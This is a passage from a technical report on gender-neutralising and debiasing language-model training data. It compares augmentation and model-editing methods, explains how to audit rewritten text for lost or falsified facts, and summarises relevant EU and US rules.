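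This produced about 63,000 sentences. The researchers added 50,000 of them to 2.2 million originals, an increase of about 2 per cent, and used the combined set to fine-tune a correction program called GECToR. They tested it on 195 sentences with "he" or "she" and on the same sentences with "they". They scored it using F0.5, which gives more weight to making correct changes than to finding every error.

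| Fine-tuning text | Score with "he" or "she" | Score with "they" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 56.33 | 50.47 | 5.86 |
| Originals and "they" sentences | 55.71 | 54.31 | 1.40 |

The score on the full test set of 4,384 sentences hardly changed (54.61 before and 54.52 after). The number of test sentences in which GECToR made "they" plural, replaced it with a gendered pronoun or changed "themself" fell from 32 to 8. The scores are averages over ten training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. The gain may be smaller on ordinary writing, because Lund and colleagues created the test sentences with the same program before correcting them by hand.

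The experiment didn't measure stereotypes or factual knowledge. But all the original sentences stayed in the training text, so any loss of facts should be small.

### Filtering the altered text

Context-CDA is a method for improving and filtering swapped text. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, designed it because plain swapping often makes small models worse at language. It has five steps:

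1. A program swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context to make it more natural.
3. The small model that is to become less biased is used to calculate each sentence's semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about its meaning.
4. The program discards the 30 per cent of sentences with the highest semantic entropy.
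5. The researchers fine-tune the small model on the rest.

To calculate semantic entropy, a program generates several rephrasings of a sentence *x* and groups those that imply each other. It then adds up the probabilities of the rephrasings in each group. For *k* groups *C*₁ to *Cₖ*, the measure is

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*Cⱼ* | *x*).

If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. The entropy is about 0.69 if they fall into two equally likely groups and about 1.39 if they fall into four.

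| Model and training | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA avoided most of the damage to language, and its bias scores were similar to or slightly better than those for plain swapping. Parihar and colleagues compared discarding 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the sentences, but this doesn't separate the effect of filtering from that of rephrasing, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

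The filter favours clear sentences, whether or not they are true. "King Victor lived with his mother" has one obvious meaning, so its rephrasings would agree and the filter would probably keep it. The neutralised claim that Marie Curie became the first person to win a Nobel Prize in 1903 is also clear and false. Llama could also invent details when it adds context, and the filter would keep any that were easy to understand. Parihar and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking and human review.

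Such a filter might be more useful for finding unclear pronouns in neutralised text. Rephrasings of the sentence about the firefighter Zachary might differ on whose parents had the unhappy relationship, which would raise the sentence's entropy. But the filter would discard the sentence rather than repair it. It would probably discard sentences about several people most often, and many facts about families and colleagues would be lost with them. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove valuable complex examples.

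### Dual Debiasing

Editing the model leaves the training text intact, but it can still remove facts from the model. Limisiewicz and colleagues designed Dual Debiasing to weaken stereotypes while preserving factual information about gender.

They gave Llama 2 13B prompts about 219 occupations that people associate with one gender, and similar prompts with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers *X* at each layer, and looked for patterns that varied with stereotypical gender *Z*. The underlying technique finds the edit *P* that changes the activity as little as possible while removing its covariance with *Z*:

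minimise E‖*PX* − *X*‖², subject to Cov(*PX*, *Z*) = 0.

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The patterns for stereotypes and facts overlap, as Veloso and Schütze also found, so this edit can also alter facts. Dual Debiasing therefore spares patterns that are much more strongly related to factual gender than to stereotypes.

In the 12 layers it edited, the method erased about 99 per cent of the covariance with stereotypical gender, but also 54 to 69 per cent of the covariance with factual gender. These percentages describe activity inside individual layers. The unedited layers can still carry information about gender, so the percentages don't measure how many facts about men and women the model lost.

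The effect on the model's answers was smaller. Limisiewicz and colleagues gave each occupation word a score for stereotypical gender, *xₛ*, and one for factual gender, *x_f*, both from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They then estimated how much each score affected the choice of pronoun:

*p*("he") − *p*("she") = *aₛxₛ* + *a_f x_f* + *b*.

| Version of Llama 2 13B | Effect of stereotypes, *aₛ* | Effect of factual gender, *a_f* |
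|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Edited without sparing factual gender | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Dual Debiasing | 0.119 | 0.206 |

Dual Debiasing cut the effect of stereotypes by 51 per cent and the effect of factual gender by 36 per cent. A word with a factual score of 1 would now raise the probability of "he" relative to "she" by about 21 percentage points instead of 32. The simpler edit halved the effect of factual gender, so trying to preserve it helped, but the loss was still considerable. Accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by only 1.4 and 0.7 points.

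The edit also caused new problems in translation. For Czech, Dual Debiasing increased the accuracy gap between male and female occupation words from 2.1 points in the original translation model to 14.6. A setting that preserved more factual gender information reduced the gap to 7.2. In German, that setting turned a 3.7-point gap into a 10.1-point gap in the opposite direction.

### FAST

FAST, a method by Chen and colleagues, corrects individual statements rather than gender in general. A developer supplies a list of biased statements, such as "Mom is more likely to take care of the child", each with a counterpart about the other group.

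To find where the model stores a bias, the researchers run it on the statement about "Mom" and record the activity in every layer. They run it again with "Dad", then put the recorded activity back into one layer at a time. They correct the layer that does most to restore the original answer, which in BERT was the last one.

They add a small network to that layer and train only the new part, which has 1.6 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. Training minimises

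loss = bias gap + α × (change in answers to the listed prompts) + β × (change in answers to prompts such as "Mom is").

The bias gap is the average difference in probability between each biased statement and its counterpart. The other two terms, which penalise unnecessary changes, proved essential. With α set to 0, BERT's StereoSet bias score was an almost ideal 50.03, but the model gave the same answer as before to only 43.75 per cent of the factual statements in BiaScope. With α set to 40, the bias score was 51.16 and the model kept its answer on 95.83 per cent of the factual statements.

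FAST was less successful on larger models. It lowered Llama 2 7B's bias score from 66.28 to 55.70, but the retention score was 78.57, so more than a fifth of the answers changed. The method also depends on a list of biases, and a developer can't list every stereotype in advance. It did carry over well to reworded versions of the listed biases in BERT, where the bias score on them improved from 59.17 to 50.80.

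### Neutral text compared with an edited model

Bartl and Leavy made one of the few direct comparisons between neutralising text and editing a model. They applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to word embeddings trained on the original text, and compared the result with embeddings trained on neutralised text.

| Measure | Original | Neutral text | Edited embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias statistic, mathematics and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | about 0 |
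| Bias statistic, professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy of sorting words into male- and female-leaning clusters | 66% | 64% | 93% |

Editing the model was far better than pre-training on neutral text at removing the direct associations that editing targets. But it made the words easier to sort by their original gender leaning, which exposed more of the indirect pattern. Neutral text had a small effect on both. Neither approach was clearly better overall, though an edit is easier to undo because the developer can keep the original model. Undoing the effects of neutral pre-training text means training the model again.

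### Choosing a design

For modernising generic wording, the safest choice is to replace words such as "mankind" and leave pronouns alone. This occasionally introduces a historical mistake, but that does much less harm than losing the gender of everyone in the text. For improving the handling of singular "they", the best-supported method is to add a limited number of clear examples, which requires no deletions.

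A developer can neutralise or swap gendered words much more freely when a program has a single task in which gender is irrelevant, such as sorting biographies by occupation. Swapping is probably better when the main problem is an unequal number of men and women.

A general-purpose model may be asked any factual question, so there is a good case for leaving its pre-training text unchanged and reducing bias later, with additional examples or a model edit that the developer has tested on factual gender. There is an equally good case for leaving archives, medical records and legal texts unchanged, because their exact wording is often part of the evidence.

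A developer who leaves the text unchanged still has to correct the bias somewhere else. But if that correction fails, the developer can replace it with a better one without first recovering lost facts.

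## Checking a pipeline before its output is used

A developer who has rewritten a million sentences can't read them all, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Automatic checks can cover every sentence, but each detects only certain kinds of error. People can detect more kinds if they know what to look for, but only in the sentences they read.

A sentence about Marie Curie shows how the checks differ. The original is "In 1903 Marie Curie became the first woman to win a Nobel Prize." The rewriter changed "woman" to "person", which makes the sentence false.

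### Word overlap

The simplest check compares the words of a rewritten sentence with those of a reference version written by a person. Besides word error rate, a common measure is BLEU, which counts matching words and short phrases and gives 100 for a perfect match. BLEU, too, makes a program that changes nothing look good. On Sun and colleagues' test sentences, the unchanged text scored 90.32, compared with 99.63 for the text rewritten by their rules.

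The new sentence about Curie keeps 12 of the original's 13 words, so it would score well against it. If the reference's writer had been told to neutralise every gendered word, the reference would also contain "person", and the false sentence would get a perfect score.

New text usually has no reference versions. A developer can instead compare each rewritten sentence with its original and flag every changed word unless it is a gendered word or a verb that has to agree with one. This would catch damaged email addresses, misspelt names and needless corrections such as "cause" to "because". It would not flag a change from "woman" to "person", because the rewriter is supposed to make that change.

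Word overlap is also a poor test of whether a text is neutral. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), a paper on translation from English to Italian, tried to sort machine translations into gendered and neutral ones by comparing each with two references, one gendered and one neutral. The table shows the percentage of translations from the program DeepL that were sorted correctly. METEOR and TER are other measures of word overlap, and the classifier is a language model trained for the task. DeepL produced almost no neutral translations, so the researchers edited neutral wording into its output.

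| Method | Gendered translations | Neutral translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 92.00% | 51.83% |
| METEOR | 94.50% | 48.67% |
| TER | 90.50% | 66.00% |
| Trained classifier | 91.00% | 88.67% |

On neutral translations, BLEU and METEOR did about as well as guessing. One reason is that translators can neutralise a sentence in many ways. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three wrote the same version in only 13.57 per cent of cases. The classifier was much better and could help a developer find gendered words that a rewriter had missed, but it can't show whether a gendered word should have stayed.

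### Similarity of meaning

BERTScore, a common measure of similarity between sentences, uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. It then matches each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other. A rewrite that drops half a sentence or garbles a name should get a low score.

BERTScore hardly responds to changes of gender, however. In the Italian experiment, DeepL's edited translations scored 84.54 against the neutral references and 84.57 against the gendered ones. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) chose BERTScore for this reason in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*. They wanted to measure other changes of meaning and tested neutrality separately. Neutral versions by professionals averaged 0.933 out of 1 when compared with the gendered sentences. The researchers treated scores above 0.879, one standard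 deviation lower, as typical of human work.

Changing "woman" to "person" would almost certainly pass such a threshold. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because the harmless change from "fireman" to "firefighter" can lower the score just as much.

### Entailment in both directions

A program can also judge whether the new sentence follows from the old one, and whether the old one follows from the new. The two answers together distinguish lost information from false statements, as these constructed examples show:

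| Change | Does the new sentence follow from the old? | Does the old follow from the new? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discovery benefited mankind → humankind | Yes | Yes | Nothing lost |
| Alex's mother → parent is a judge | Yes | No | True but vaguer |
| Curie was the first woman → person to win | No | Yes, if the reader knows that Curie was a woman | May be false |
| An emotional woman → a sentimental person called | No | No | Different claim |

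This is the first check that should catch the error about Curie, because the new sentence doesn't follow from the old one. A developer could reject every new sentence that doesn't follow from its original.

Rejecting every neutralised sentence that no longer implies the original would be too strict, because neutralising nearly always removes some information. A developer could give the program the whole document instead of one sentence. If the rest of the document still implies the person's gender, that information is not lost.

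The check depends on how accurately the program interprets the text. It may treat "woman" and "person" as near-synonyms and miss that changing "the first woman" to "the first person" changes the claim. It may also miss a pronoun that has become ambiguous.

### Comparing extracted facts

Another kind of program lists the facts in each version, such as who did what and when, and compares the lists. It can also compare the information about people's gender in each version.

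*ConGA* (2026) describes a method of this kind for translations from English to Italian. It labels the gender of each person in both versions and uses identifiers to match mentions of the same person. Two scores summarise the result:

precision = correctly gendered mentions / all gendered mentions in the translation

recall = correctly gendered mentions / all gendered mentions in the original.

For neutralising, the rewritten text would replace the translation. Because a rewriter is meant to remove gender, even a good one would have low recall, so somebody first has to mark the mentions that should stay gendered. Suppose there are 40 of these, and after rewriting, 30 mentions still have a gender, 27 of them correct. Precision is 90 per cent (27 out of 30) and recall is 67.5 per cent (27 out of 40). Low recall indicates overcorrection, while low precision indicates that the rewriter has given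 people the wrong gender.

*GATE X-E* (2024) gives instructions for deciding, person by person, which words in a sentence should stay gendered. In "His uncle talks to himself", translated from Turkish, "his" should be neutralised because nothing in the Turkish sentence gives the gender of the person whose uncle he is. "Uncle" should stay because the Turkish word refers to a man.

For the Curie sentence, a detailed list of facts would include "first woman to win a Nobel Prize" before rewriting and "first person to win a Nobel Prize" afterwards, so comparing the two lists would reveal the change. Checking the new claim against a database of prizewinners would also show that it is false. But a program that extracts less detail might record only that Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903, which is the same in both versions, and so miss the error. Before relying on such a program, a developer should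 test it on sentences with words like "first" and "only".

### Human audit

An auditor who checks the neutralised text against the original for changed facts will probably notice that "first woman" has become "first person". An auditor who sees only the neutralised text would have to know who won before 1903 to catch the error. Auditors should therefore see both versions and be told to check whether the new one contains anything false or omits anything important.

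Language models can do some of this checking, but perhaps not all of it. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) compares a person's ratings of Polish translations with a language model's. The correlation was 0.77 for completeness and 0.58 for structure, but only 0.20 for clarity and 0.14 for correct language. Newer models may agree with people more closely, but a developer should measure that agreement before relying on them.

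### Test sets that include sentences to leave alone

All these checks apply to text that a developer has already rewritten. Before rewriting the text, the developer can use a test set to measure whether a rewriter makes the right choices. The set needs both sentences that should be neutralised and sentences that should stay gendered.

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* introduced GeNTE, a test set of 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament with Italian translations. In 750 of them (Set-N), gender is unknown or irrelevant, and the translation should be neutral. In the other 750 (Set-G), the English sentence gives someone's gender, and the translation should keep it. "It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence" is in Set-N because "his" could refer to any employer. "I would like to thank Commissioner Byrne for his cooperation" is in Set-G. A word list couldn't be used to separate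 these two sentences, because the only gendered word in both is "his".

The next table shows why both sets are necessary by comparing two imaginary rewriters, one that neutralises everything and one that tries to preserve factual gender.

| Correct results | Neutralises everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sentences to neutralise | 100 | 90 |
| 100 sentences to leave gendered | 0 | 85 |
| All 200 | 100 (50%) | 175 (87.5%) |

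A test with only the first kind of sentence would give the indiscriminate rewriter a perfect score. Making the rewriter more cautious could only lower that score, so relying on the test would encourage overcorrection.

Sun and colleagues' test has this weakness because all 500 of its sentences need neutralising. Piergentili and colleagues used only the 750 sentences of Set-N, which also all need neutralising. Amrhein and colleagues added sentences with no gendered words, which shows whether a rewriter damages other text but not whether it recognises factual gender.

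*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek. The extended version, mGeNTE, has 1,500 entries for each of the four languages, divided equally between the two sets. The researchers tested five language models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters. The models consistently kept gender where the English sentence stated it but often failed to translate neutrally where they should have. The researchers had to test both kinds of sentence to establish that the main problem was too little neutralising.

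Savoldi and colleagues scored the translations with GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels on 92 per cent of 1,000 translations. But they instructed it to count any neutral phrase as correct, even if the original gave the person's gender. A translation of a Set-G sentence is marked wrong if it contains no gendered phrases, but it passes if it keeps one correctly gendered phrase and neutralises another. A developer who wants to detect partial overcorrection should therefore score each person in a sentence separately.

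mGeNTE also can't simply be reused for English rewriters. Most of its English sentences in Set-N contain no gendered words, so a model can recognise them by the absence of words like "he" and "Mrs". Savoldi and colleagues found signs that their best model did this. A neutraliser can't use that shortcut, because every sentence it has to judge contains a gendered word. The researchers also edited sentences about several people so that everyone in them needed the same treatment, but a sentence in real text can need both. In "Mankind did not send a woman into space until 1963", a rewriter should change "mankind" and keep "woman".

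A test set for English neutralisers should include such mixed sentences, along with pairs like the ones about the employer and Commissioner Byrne. The developer should report the two kinds of result separately, because a combined average depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains.

### What published audits checked

Three published checks on rewritten text differ in size, but the questions they asked differ more.

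| Source | Sample | Method | Main result | Did it look for changed facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 500 sentence pairs | A program compared the output with neutral versions prepared by people | 0.63% of words wrong, for the rules | No |
| Qian and colleagues | 300 passages | Two of four experts read each passage | Changed facts reported in 44.7%, incomplete or incorrect edits in 25.7% | Yes |
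| *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* | 100 sentences | Researchers compared the output of several prompts with their own labels | 96% accuracy for the best prompt | No |

None of the three studies measured how often a neutralising program changes facts in ordinary text. Sun and colleagues left out sentences about more than one person. Qian and colleagues' experts read passages rewritten by paid workers rather than by a program, and most of the changes they reviewed were not neutralisations. The 2026 dataset contains sentences that ChatGPT made up to illustrate stereotypes, so they included few real facts to lose.

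The 96 per cent figure is probably too high as well. The researchers used the same 100 sentences to choose the best of several prompts and to measure its accuracy, so the chosen prompt may have suited those sentences by luck. Even without this problem, four errors in 100 sentences could reflect a true error rate of about 1 to 10 per cent. Most of the errors were minor cases of neutralising too much, but such errors would matter more in text about real people.

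Two annotators later checked 200 sentences from the finished dataset, including masculine and feminine ones. They judged whether each sentence matched its gender label, whether its gender was ambiguous and whether it was grammatical. At least 95.5 per cent of the sentences matched their labels, and at least 97.5 per cent were grammatical. The false sentence about Curie could pass all three tests if it were labelled neutral.

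Qian and colleagues asked their experts about changed facts, but the two experts gave the same answer for only 74 per cent of passages, the lowest agreement on any of the five kinds of problem. At least one expert reported a change in 44.7 per cent of passages, so both did in only about 19 per cent. A developer should therefore give auditors a written definition of a changed fact, with examples. It could state, for instance, whether changing an invented character's pronoun counts.

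### How many sentences to read

Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen sentences from a rewritten text and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually look for the rate at which the probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

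The true rate could therefore be almost 1 per cent, or nearly 10,000 bad sentences in a million. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sentences read.

| Sentences read without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | Bad sentences in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |

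Reading 30,000 sentences at a minute each would take 500 hours. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error, so the true limits are higher.

A random sample is particularly likely to miss errors in rare kinds of sentences. Suppose gender is an essential fact in one sentence in 200, such as those about the first woman in a profession or about laws that applied only to men. A million sentences would include 5,000 of these, but a random sample of 300 would contain only one or two on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent, and in that case the audit would miss the problem even if the rewriter had damaged all 5,000.

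These sentences therefore need a sample of their own. A developer can search the original text for medical terms, statistics and phrases such as "first woman", "only men" and "women could not", then have auditors read 300 of the results. If the auditors find no errors, probably no more than about 1 per cent of such sentences are wrong, or 50 out of 5,000.

A search finds only the phrases on its list, so the general sample is still necessary. Separate samples would also be useful for sentences about women, where rewriters make more errors, and for passages about several people, where "they" is most likely to be unclear.

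### Testing the trained model

Text that passes these checks may still have unwanted effects on a model. To measure them, a developer needs a control model trained with the same settings on the same amount of unaltered text. The two texts should also contain the same documents. If a filter removes badly rewritten documents from the neutral text, the developer should remove their originals from the control text too. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the missing documents.

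This comparison is expensive for large models. Qian and colleagues used 256 graphics processors for about three days to train the larger version of FairBERTa. A developer can save money by first comparing smaller models, though the results may not hold for larger ones.

The developer should test both models for stereotypes, knowledge of factual gender, bias against other groups and performance on the intended task, because looking at only one of these can be misleading. In a combined set of word association tests, 60.0 per cent revealed significant bias in RoBERTa but only 36.7 per cent did in FairBERTa. However, another test found more age bias in FairBERTa.

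DiFair, BiaScope and GKnow provide ready-made questions about factual gender, and the questions on difference awareness cover cases where groups should receive different answers. But Zakizadeh and colleagues replaced the names in DiFair's sentences with random ones, so a developer also needs questions about real people, including obscure people, whose gender a model has the fewest chances to learn.

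The developer should set limits for each test before seeing the results. The following table is an invented example, and its limits are not recommendations. The figures for the models are averages over several training runs.

| Test | Ordinary text | Neutral text | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 300 random sentences | – | 0 | At most 1 | Pass |
| Errors in 300 sentences where gender is an essential fact | – | 2 | At most 3 | Pass |
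| Preference for stereotyped sentences (ideal: 50%) | 61% | 55% | Falls by at least 3 points | Pass |
| Correct gender, famous people | 98% | 98% | Falls by at most 1 point | Pass |
| Correct gender, people mentioned in one document | 74% | 58% | Falls by at most 3 points | **Fail** |
| Gap in accuracy between age groups | 3 points | 4 points | Rises by at most 2 points | Pass |
| Accuracy on the intended task | 88.2% | 88.0% | Falls by at most 0.5 points | Pass |

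This pipeline fails despite passing six of the seven tests. The auditors found few errors because "they" is not false when it refers to a woman. But for people mentioned in only one document, the original pronoun was often the model's only evidence of their gender. An average over all the questions about people might have hidden this loss if most of the questions were about famous people.

The developer could now keep the pronouns of named people and retrain the model. They would then need to repeat all the tests, since this change could bring back some of the stereotypes. The tests should include new questions about obscure people, because a pipeline adjusted to pass one set of questions may do worse on others.

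### Records to keep

Developers can correct such mistakes only if the original text still exists. They should therefore store it unaltered, with an identifier that links each document to its rewritten version.

A change log should record each replacement, its position in the document and the rule or model that made it. If a rule turned every "policewoman" into "police officers", the developer can use the log to find and correct all the affected sentences at once. Auditors can also use it to sample particular kinds of change. For trained rewriters and language models, the developer has to create the log afterwards by comparing the original text with the rewritten text.

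The records should also include the word lists, with the date of each version and the reasons for any exemptions. Sun and colleagues published their list, so anyone can check it for mistakes. For a prompted model, the records should include the exact prompt, settings and model version. Both *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* and Savoldi and colleagues warn that later results can differ because companies update their commercial models. Running the same prompt again may not reproduce the training text, so the developer should store the output as well.

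### Legal requirements

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take suitable steps to reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The article does not mention neutralising, which could help with the first requirement but conflict with the second if it adds errors or removes facts that the system needs.

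An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Developers must also not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order criticises an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, so a model that described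 a King Victor would probably violate the first principle.

The order does not mention neutralising either, but it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that should not distort a model's answers, so an agency might ask why a developer had neutralised its training text. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to include the two principles in their contracts and to ask suppliers for documentation about their models.
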